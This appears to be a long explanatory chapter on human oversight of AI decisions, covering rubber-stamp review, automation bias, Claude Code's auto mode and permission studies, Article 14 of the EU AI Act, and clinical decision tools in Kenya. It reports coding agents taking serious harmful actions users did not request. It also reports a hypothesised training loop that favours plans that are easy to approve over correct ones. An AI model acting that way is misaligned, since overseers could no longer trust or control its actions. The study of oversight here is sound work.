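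Passing the test is also weaker evidence here than it was for the doctors. Suppose students whom advisors send to the financial aid office later get lower grades than similar students. The advisors may have correctly identified students with money problems and helped them, but not enough to make up for those problems. Or the advice may have been useless. The records would look the same either way. Schechtman and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of such data can establish expert targeting.

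For this reason they also read the advisors' comments, which often mentioned personal circumstances, money problems and career goals. The comments show that advisors gathered information missing from the administrative data and used it to choose what to suggest, but not that students did better as a result.

Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two out of three interventions were "plausibly" expertly targeted. Any expertly targeted intervention should pass their test, but others can pass it too, so two-thirds is an upper limit if the sample was large enough to detect the real cases. They also could not get the software's past predictions or details of its model, so they had to use the university's administrative data as a stand-in for what the algorithm could have used.

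### Radiologists

In a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, radiologists also had information that the AI lacked. They were given predictions from CheXpert, an AI tool for reading chest X-rays. The tool was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists, but access to its predictions did not improve their average performance. In The Atlantic, David Autor and James Manyika say that accuracy declined, which is a stronger claim than the one in the sentence they quote from the researchers.

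The researchers explain that the radiologists relied on the AI in the wrong cases. When the AI was confident, the radiologists often replaced its prediction with their own, and when it was unsure, they often adopted its prediction over their own better one.

In Donahue and colleagues' example, the doctor who trusted the algorithm for the wrong patients did worse than without it. If the radiologists made the same mistake on some scans but used the AI well on others, the losses could cancel the gains, and the AI would seem to have made no difference.

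Autor and Manyika see a deeper problem in CheXpert's design. Its makers built it to read scans like a radiologist, but it could not use the medical histories, conversations and other test results that radiologists rely on. A radiologist who disagreed with CheXpert could not talk with it to find out why, as she could with another doctor, so she could only choose between its answer and her own.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Colorado social workers couldn't discuss anything with their tool either. It gave them a number from 1 to 20 without explaining why it was high or low. But they knew that the number came from past records and did not reflect the new allegation. The score also summarized files that a busy team might otherwise have skimmed. CheXpert analyzed the same image as the radiologist, so its advice probably overlapped more with what the radiologist had taken in.

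### What separated helpful overrides from harmful ones

People can have information the tool lacks and still override it badly. Hiring managers could meet applicants and bail judges could hear defendants' cases, but most of the judges, and the managers who made the most exceptions, did worse than the tool.

The social workers also had the advantage of knowing which of their information the tool lacked. A hiring manager who saw only that an applicant was in the middle group had less to go on when judging whether a good interview impression came from something the test had missed or something it had already measured. Grimon and Mills think the social workers probably succeeded because they had extra information and understood the tool's inputs. They consider this consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of experiments on people working with AI.

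It also seems to help when the person has to decide something the tool hasn't already answered. The Colorado score and the Georgia State alert estimated who was at risk, and staff then decided what would help. The job test and the bail algorithm answered the same question the person had to decide, so the person could contribute only by disagreeing. Albright's results suggest that this may make the choice about blame.

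A manager under pressure to fill a vacancy or a judge facing an election also has reasons to follow the advice or depart from it that have nothing to do with its accuracy. The Colorado teams had to agree on each decision and kept notes of their discussions, which may have made it harder for one person's hunch or worry to settle a case. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams. But teams made the decisions both with and without the tool, so the trial can't show whether teams would do better than individuals.

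These cases contrast partly because the researchers made different comparisons. If Hoffman and colleagues had reported only that the job test increased how long people stayed, hiring would look like a success for people working with a tool. The evidence that discretion did harm comes from their finding about exceptions. In Colorado, the direct evidence shows that the tool helped the teams, while the case for the teams' discretion depends mainly on the estimate of what the score would have done alone.

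The Colorado teams' advantage could also shrink. The score they used left out the hotline report because the text never reached the state's servers, but a language model could read it if the agency allowed it. The team would then have less to add, though a member might still, for example, remember something from an earlier visit that they never wrote down.

The ward manager made two changes to the roster, and the one based on her doubts about the newly qualified nurse is more like a hiring manager's exception. She may well be right, but the hospital would have more reason to trust such doubts if it kept a record of whether her earlier ones had proved correct.

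## How human review turns into routine approval

The ward manager knows her staff and can change the roster herself. Suppose the hospital tries to save her time by moving roster approval to a central office, where one reviewer must approve 60 rosters by five o'clock. No roster takes effect without him, so the hospital still has a human in the loop, but within a few weeks he is approving nearly everything.

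### A reviewer's day

A reviewer who must check sixty rosters in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. He spends 25 minutes on the first and finds nothing wrong. By eleven o'clock he is far behind, so he starts checking only whether the program has displayed a warning.

More time would help him less than it seems. The program already applies the rules on rest hours and staff numbers, so he rarely finds a mistake by applying them again. The mistakes he could usefully catch depend on facts the program lacks, such as the nurse's dying father. But his screen shows only the program's data, and he has never met the nurses.

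In the afternoon he notices a ward with three agency nurses on the same night. He cannot change the roster, but he can send it back with a comment for a senior manager to look at the next day. If he does that and the ward ends up short of staff, people will ask why he interfered, but if he approves the roster and the night goes badly, he can point to the program's recommendation, as Albright suggested bail judges could. He approves it, and nobody tells him how the night went.

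Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control by giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do so.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave a similar job to small groups of psychologists and computer scientists. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline marks, or on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught, but choosing the enjoyable answers is unlikely to be a good way to find errors.

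### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily, even when it is wrong. People can also trust a computer too little, as the radiologists sometimes did.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which carries out programming tasks over many steps by reading files and running commands. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before each action. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to use it in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

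Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people. Fatigue could explain the drop, but unless the researchers randomized when the command appeared, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

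The testers' own work was also not at risk, which may have made them more careless than they would be at their jobs. The experiment had no comparison group judging the same commands without an AI agent proposing them, so it cannot distinguish automation bias from ordinary inattention.

Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its product. In "auto mode", a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so having them review everything auto mode let through would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. People who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might do better. Anthropic did not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this test, and a system can catch many dangerous commands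 by blocking too much.

### The better the system, the weaker the backup

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the central one: as an automated system becomes more capable, its operators lose skill and awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

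Suppose the roster program makes a serious mistake in one roster out of 20. The central reviewer sees 60 rosters a day, and about three of them contain such a mistake. He has good reason to look carefully, and he gets practice at recognising mistakes. A better version makes a serious mistake in one roster out of 1,000, so he gets a bad roster about once every 17 working days. He has approved hundreds of good rosters since the last bad one, and the remaining mistakes are probably the hardest to see.

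Suppose also that he catches 80% of the first program's mistakes and only 10% of the second's. For every 1,000 rosters, the first program makes 50 mistakes, and ten reach the wards. The second makes one, which has a 90% chance of reaching them. The wards are much better off with the second program, even though the reviewer has become nearly useless. Bainbridge's point is therefore compatible with automating more, but it does mean the hospital should not count on the reviewer to stop a rare failure. This matters most when a single failure could be disastrous.

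### Air France 447

In June 2009, the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze over on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The fault was temporary and fairly routine, but the autopilot could not fly without airspeed data. It switched itself off, as designed, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand.

In The Atlantic magazine, Autor and Manyika retell what followed, quoting a book by the engineer and historian David Mindell. The crew faced at least 19 warning and caution messages and some inconsistent information, and they had little recent experience of flying the aircraft by hand. They let it enter a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and it fell at 10,000 feet a minute. By Mindell's account, it was still a perfectly good aeroplane. An old technique for flying without reliable airspeed was to lower the nose and keep the wings level, but the crew could not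 make sense of the situation in time to use it, and the plane crashed.

Autor and Manyika see two design failures. The autopilot returned control abruptly and gave the crew no useful help in understanding what had happened. It had also flown so well the rest of the time that the pilots were out of practice. We can't tell from one accident how much each failure contributed, since nineteen alarms in the dark might have confused even a crew that flew by hand every week.

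Most people who review AI decisions have more time than the pilots did, but they can face the same kind of handover. If Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, it goes back to asking the user for approval, and can wait for an answer. The user may have spent the past hour on something else, and must now judge the next step of a long task when something seems to be going wrong.

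### Supervising agents

Older AI systems usually gave a reviewer one output to check, such as a risk score. An agent may search files, write and run programs, contact other systems and change its plan several times before it finishes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current products don't equip people to supervise all this work, and that using agents makes people worse at supervising it.

Part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that users have to get their own work done while also judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. To judge an action properly, they need to remember the plan, what the agent has already done and what could go wrong next. The record that would help is long and technical, and it grows faster than anyone can read it. Meanwhile, the agent keeps asking for permission, and users stop paying attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues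 call approval fatigue.

They also argue that people who delegate more work gradually lose the skill to check it, or never develop that skill. A later section presents the evidence for this. The experiment with paid testers is consistent with attention fading within a session, but it provides no evidence about skill loss over months.

Mitchell and colleagues' most original argument is that training could reinforce routine approval. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users accept the results. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary is fluent and confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, further training can favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are right. Users then have even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it. The researchers present this loop as a possibility,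 and their paper reports no experiment of its own.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives the user documents to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan.

### What users of a coding agent do

Data from real use suggests that people do adapt, though it is harder to say whether they adapt well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code up to early 2026, before auto mode became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

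Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step (human in the loop), while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong (human on the loop). The explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections. In these cases, users were probably often adding something the agent did not know, which a click on "approve" cannot do. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. (Claude, Anthropic's own model, sorted the reasons into categories.)

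The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request. This requires less constant attention from users, who can answer a specific question instead of watching a stream of steps. But an agent can ask only about gaps it has some sign of. A roster agent with no hint of a family illness has no reason to ask about it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

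By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. A perfectly careful person would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. Their settings are better evidence that many had given up on reviewing each step. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking.

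But when the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. People may look harder at a plan because it is a decision worth making. Plans are also more often a matter of preference, so users may have more to reject. Reviewing the plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

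### Fewer approvals or better ones

Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that asking people to approve every step works badly. Its solution was to make auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

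Mitchell and colleagues also favour automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement, and they suggest grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. They want employers to support the people who remain responsible with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They say that reviewers should not benefit when the output is approved.

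The disagreement is about what happens once the routine requests disappear. Users might have more attention for the few decisions that matter, or they might lose track of the task and be unable to judge those decisions either. Bainbridge's argument implies that they will lose track. The Anthropic studies do not settle this, because none of them tested how well people judge the occasional request that still reaches them in auto mode.

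In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation requests are unsafe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which limits the damage whether or not anyone notices the mistake.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

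The provider must supply the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Under the article, the provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

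None of these rules apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into products already covered by EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

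Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing each case or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Its requirement on awareness of automation bias is also modest, because the central reviewer could be fully aware of the bias and still have to approve 60 rosters by five o'clock.

### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Gaube and colleagues cite Ben Green's work on the point that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible. Green has also criticised rules that require human review because they can legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a town wants to use a program that wrongly rejects one benefit claim in ten. If an officer must check every decision, officials can point to that check instead of defending the error rate, even if the officer has two minutes for each decision and approves nearly all of them. The requirement makes the program easier to adopt without making it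 more accurate, and the officer can be blamed for its mistakes.

Other researchers reply that the law should require oversight that works, and they have tried to specify what that takes. Faas and colleagues summarise four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the power to change what happens, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act (a tired person may not be), and want to do the job properly.

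Gaube and colleagues, like the EDPS, judge oversight by its results. They argue that it often needs several layers. The officer who sees one claim at a time could easily miss a pattern of wrongful rejections. Someone who compares thousands of outcomes over several months could find the pattern and have the program retrained or redesigned.

This reply answers Green only if the organisation changes something when the conditions are not met. If nobody could check the claims properly in the time available, the town would have to hire more officers, limit what the program may decide or stop using it. If the town merely records that it has considered the conditions, that record could legitimise the program just as the officer's signature did. Gaube and colleagues list what to do when effective oversight is impossible as an open question.

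### A test for real oversight

An organisation can use these conditions as a short test of its own arrangements. Sterz and colleagues did not include feedback in their four conditions, but without it reviewers cannot learn which of their doubts are worth acting on.

| The reviewer needs | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Independent information | Can the reviewer get relevant facts from somewhere other than the system? |
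| Time | How long does a careful check take, and does the reviewer have that long for each case? |
| Skill | Could the reviewer do the task without the system, and have they done so recently? |
| Authority | Can the reviewer change or stop the decision before it takes effect, without being punished for a reasonable override that turns out badly? |
| Feedback | Does the reviewer find out what happened after approvals as well as overrides? |

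The central reviewer clearly lacks the necessary information, time, authority and feedback. The ward manager has the necessary information, skill and authority, but she rarely learns whether her changes were right.

The hospital can also plant known errors in the system's output to see whether reviewers catch them, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. It might slip in a roster that includes a nurse who is on leave, and withdraw it before it reaches the ward. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to score well on it. The hospital can plant only the errors it has thought of, so a reviewer who spots every nurse on leave might still have no way of finding out about the dying father.

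## Designing how people and AI reach a decision together

The central reviewer has 60 rosters to approve by five o'clock and sees each one only after the program has finished it. The hospital could instead involve a person earlier, have them review fewer rosters, or show them different information.

In The Atlantic, David Autor and James Manyika distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, from collaboration tools, such as chainsaws and stethoscopes, which are useful only to people with the relevant expertise. This resembles the distinction between automation and augmentation. One product can contain both kinds of tool, but they argue that AI cannot automate a task and collaborate on it at the same time. They also argue that a tool that tries to automate a task and fails is usually a poor collaborator too.

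Autor and Manyika compare two cockpit devices. The autopilot on Air France 447 was an automation tool, which flew the aircraft until it no longer could. A heads-up display is a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight that combines pitch, direction, power and airspeed into one symbol, so the pilot doesn't have to work it out from several instruments. The pilot still flies the aircraft, and so already has both hands on the controls if the display fails during a landing. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when an automatic system does the landing. They give no figures, and crews may use the two in different weather, so this is weak evidence.

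They think automation is right for some tasks, since nobody wants to collaborate with a gearbox or steer an office lift. But they warn against automating a whole job when the machine can do only parts of it. At a General Motors plant that opened in 1984 as the "factory of the future", robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another. The company closed the plant in 1992.

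Autor and Manyika also suggest that automation has not delivered what it promised if an expert must still stand ready as the last defence against disaster. By that test, the hospital can safely automate calculating rest hours, but not staffing Thursday night. For that it needs a collaboration tool, and designing one requires several more specific choices.

### Who handles the case

Some cases never need to reach a person. A simple rule sends people the cases on which the AI is least confident, but a case that is hard for the AI may be even harder for the person. *Learning to defer* trains a system to take both into account. The system either decides a case itself or passes it to a person, and training looks for the rule *d* that makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

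(1 − *d*(*x*)) × *L*(AI) + *d*(*x*) × (*L*(person) + *c*)

*x* stands for the recorded facts of the case, and *d*(*x*) is 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if the system decides. *L* is the cost of any mistake by the AI or the person, and *c* is the cost of the person's time. The best rule passes a kind of case to the person whenever their expected cost, including their time, is lower than the AI's.

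Suppose a badly staffed shift costs 1 unit and the manager's time to check a shift costs 0.02. On night shifts with newly qualified staff, the program gets 10% wrong and the manager gets 5% wrong. Passing one of these shifts to her costs 0.07 on average (0.02 for her time and 0.05 for her errors), while leaving it to the program costs 0.10, so she should decide. On ordinary day shifts, the program gets 1% wrong and she gets none wrong. Passing one of these to her costs 0.02, while leaving it to the program costs 0.01 on average, so the program should decide.

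The rule can miss mistakes caused by facts missing from the records. Suppose the program's mistakes on day shifts all happen when a nurse has an emergency that nobody has entered. This happens in ten of 1,000 day shifts, and their records look exactly like the other 990, so the system can only pass all 1,000 to the manager or keep them all. Passing them on would prevent the ten bad shifts but use manager time valued at 20. Keeping them is the better choice on the recorded facts, so the ten bad shifts go ahead.

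A deferral rule can also miss recorded facts that the model does not use. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients whose measurements match at one moment, although one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A model that uses only that moment's measurements gives both the same prediction. A deferral rule with the same inputs would also treat them alike, but a nurse who had been there since the morning would treat them differently.

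The fact-checking research described earlier supports dividing cases between people and AI. But a claim that needs checking is usually public, so a fact-checker is less likely than a ward manager to know a decisive fact that no record contains. People who know such facts need to be able to take back a case the system has kept. The manager should be able to open and change any day shift as soon as she hears about an emergency.

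A deferral rule also gets out of date. It is based on whether people or the AI tended to do better in past cases, and that can change. When ambulance diversions made the AI's bed forecasts worse, a rule trained the month before would still have left the forecasting to the AI.

### Who judges first

People who see the AI's answer first may never form their own. Sokol and colleagues criticise most "decision support" for giving doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their judgement. They identify anchoring (sticking to a first impression) and premature closure (settling on an answer before considering the evidence) as common faults in diagnostic reasoning. Showing doctors the AI's answer at the start could encourage either.

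*Cognitive forcing* means designing a procedure so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. In one simple version, they record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is particularly useful for helping people remember local knowledge. If the ward manager writes down her worry about Thursday night before she opens the roster, her note will remind her of it even if the roster looks tidy.

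*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) studied this arrangement with 1,096 people recruited online. Each participant read about 50 defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or commit another crime if released before trial. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew what had happened. The score for each prediction was one minus the squared error. A prediction of 30% earned 0.91 if the defendant did neither and 0.51 otherwise.

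People who worked alone averaged 0.719. Those who gave their own estimate, then saw an algorithm's and could revise, averaged 0.770. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The advice helped, but this comparison doesn't show whether the order mattered. In an earlier experiment that compared several arrangements on the same task, people predicted best when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

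Even then, the advice sometimes did harm. Noti and Chen reanalysed the earlier experiment and found that people's first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of predictions. In about a third of those cases, or roughly one prediction in nine overall, people then changed their estimate for the worse.

Judging first also did not keep people's views independent. Participants who worked alone put the risk at zero in 10.5% of their predictions, and these were more accurate than their other predictions. The algorithm never predicted zero, and participants who saw its estimate after every case almost stopped predicting zero, even in their first answers. A ward manager who sees the program's choice after each of her own might likewise start to choose more as it does, which might make her own judgement less useful.

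Recording a person's first view before the AI comments makes it easier to measure what the AI contributes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after a language model commented. This let the researchers compare the plans from before and after the comments. On-site physicians, who had examined the patient themselves, assessed both plans without knowing which was which.

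The main drawback is the extra time, because the person has to make every judgement twice. People may also be reluctant to change what they have written. On average, Noti and Chen's participants moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate to the algorithm's, although the algorithm's forecasts were usually more accurate overall.

### When to advise

A system can also show its advice only when the advice is likely to help. Noti and Chen trained a second model to decide when to show it, using 6,250 predictions that people had made without help. They labelled a prediction as needing advice if the algorithm had been more accurate than the person. In a new experiment, the second model used the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the participant's own first estimate. It showed the advice for 37% of predictions, and this choice was right 74% of the time.

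The table compares the five groups. A "false alarm" is a defendant the participant rated high-risk who kept to the terms of release, and a "miss" is one the participant rated low-risk who broke them.

| When participants saw the advice | Average score | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always, after judging | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
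| When the second model predicted it would help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it was in fact better (needs hindsight) | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

Selective advice led to better results than constant advice. Showing advice less often was not enough by itself, because people who saw it at random did worse than those who always saw it. The last row shows how much choosing better when to show advice might add, though no real system could achieve that result.

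People also followed advice more closely when they saw it less often. With selective advice, they moved 81% of the way to the algorithm's estimate, compared with 32% when advice appeared every time. Part of that difference may come from selective advice being better timed, but Noti and Chen also found that participants in the random group who happened to see less advice followed it more closely.

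The improvement came with more misses, so a court that mainly wants to avoid releasing people who will offend again might prefer constant advice despite its lower average score.

Selective advice could also work badly for someone with local knowledge. The second model is likely to learn that an unusual first estimate means the person needs help. That made sense in the experiment, because the participants had almost no information that the algorithm lacked. On a ward, an unusual estimate may be the only sign in the system that the manager knows something the algorithm doesn't. The advice would then appear when she should ignore it, and its rarity would make it more persuasive. A hospital would have to train such a model on its own managers' judgements and the outcomes of those judgements.

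### A background check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had to work out in everyday practice when AI should give advice. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. In February 2024, Penda gave these clinicians AI Consult, a tool that used a language model to comment on their notes when they pressed a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

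*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a redesigned tool that checks every visit in the background. Each time the clinician completes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model reviews the notes so far. A green tick means it has found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert marks a serious risk, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can do so without changing the plan.

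Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Red alerts also appeared too often for missing details of a patient's history, so Penda raised the threshold. It also changed the instructions so that the model would not ask for tests its clinics could not do. The first design had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

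Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and recorded 39,849 visits. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. They judged only the written records, so better notes could have made the care look better. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study, co-wrote it and chose the raters. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

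In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues looked for an effect on patients. They followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no part in the research.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or a missed diagnosis. These raw figures partly reflect differences between clinics, because one clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated slightly fewer failures with the tool, but the range, from 13 fewer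 per 1,000 patients to one more, was still compatible with no effect.

Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the records again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better in the AI group. Only about 2% of treatments failed in either group, so there was little room for these improvements to show up as better health within two weeks. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller reduction. They also gave clinicians no extra encouragement to use the advice, and the model, GPT-4o, was already old when the trial was published in 2026.

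One case shows how such a tool can work with what the clinician notices. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She says that on any other day she would have sent the child home. AI Consult works only from what clinicians enter, so it depended on her to listen to the heart and enter what she heard.

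### What to show

When an AI gives advice, the person has to judge how far to trust it, and designers often try to help by showing how uncertain the AI is. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, using a prototype much like the roster program. The prototype forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent, then suggests changes to individual shifts. Sixteen hospital staff tried it, twelve of them ward managers or their assistants.

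The forecasts appeared as a line, with or without a shaded band that was wider when the forecast was less certain. On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants scored at least 0.94 at finding the days on which the roster needed changing, but only 0.38 at finding the days with the most certain forecast of care needs. Many looked at how high or low the band went instead of how wide it was, even after reading a note on how to interpret it.

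The bands also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions, from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. This drop probably reflected confusion, because these participants had misread the bands, though lower confidence would be good if it matched the quality of the forecasts. One participant asked what she was supposed to do with the uncertainty. Another suggested keeping a spare nurse available on days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend showing such suggestions on the screen, perhaps with a plain written warning instead of a band.

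Explanations were more popular than the bands but had no clear effect on decisions. One version of the prototype gave a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", under each suggested change. Most participants liked this, and several said it made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet participants accepted an average of 4.5 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.4 without.

Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants spent about 64% of their time looking at the roster when the explanations were there, compared with 71% when they weren't. The researchers suspect that people took the explanation as reassurance and checked less. Some of the drop must come from the time it takes to read the extra text. But "reduction of overstaffing" gives a manager little to check anyway, because it only names the goal. A more useful explanation might say that Thursday has five nurses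 for a forecast need of four, and that the change assumes a particular nurse can work on Friday, which the manager may know is wrong.

That explanation also shows which facts the program has used. Knowing this made people more accurate in the product-demand experiments, where they had tended to give an algorithm's advice the same weight every time. Listing what the program leaves out could be just as useful. A line such as "does not include today's handover" would show the manager where her own knowledge is most likely to matter. The list has to be short, because three participants in the scheduling study overlooked the explanations and others complained about too much text.

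The prototype used 22 invented nurses, so the participants had no local knowledge of them. The study therefore can't show whether a manager would find an explanation more useful, or a bad suggestion easier to spot, on her own ward.

### What the ward managers asked for

The participants drew on their experience of real rosters, and much of what they wanted concerned the people being scheduled. One pointed out that colleagues have many wishes about their shifts, so a person should look at the plan again. Another wanted to know each person's qualifications, since a nursing assistant can't replace a registered nurse. Half explicitly welcomed AI support, provided it could account for individual preferences and fairness. One thought it better to build a basic structure first and then adjust it with the AI's help than to receive a finished plan.

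Nurses' preferences are hard to turn into rules for a rostering program. If the program grants everyone the same number of wishes, a nurse who asks for one free evening a month gets everything she wants, while a single parent who needs most evenings free gets very little. Rollwagen and colleagues argue that a fair roster may also need to spread overtime and heavy shifts evenly. They want nurses as well as managers to help design the system, and people to review how it uses nurses' preferences. They also warn that a convincing explanation can make an unfair roster look fair.

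One participant worried that the personnel department could use an optimised roster to argue for fewer staff. Whether this happens depends on who has access to the results and what the hospital has agreed to use them for, so a better interface cannot prevent it.

### How to disagree

The managers wanted the final say, but the hospital learns very little from an override alone. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend letting planners record why they accepted or rejected a suggestion. The hospital could then group overrides by reason and check what happened afterwards in each group.

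At Penda, Korom and colleagues tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert from the AI tool still in place, which they called the "left in red" rate. The tool also ran in the background for a comparison group of clinicians who couldn't see its alerts. After a month, clinicians who saw the alerts were leaving only slightly fewer unresolved than those who didn't. Their rate fell substantially after Penda had respected colleagues coach them and showed each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's.

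But the rate counts every unresolved alert the same way, whether the clinician clicked past it without reading it or left it because the patient can't afford the drug. Ranking clinicians by this rate may therefore discourage good overrides along with careless ones.

Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan family doctors review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The panel rated 92% of the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases.

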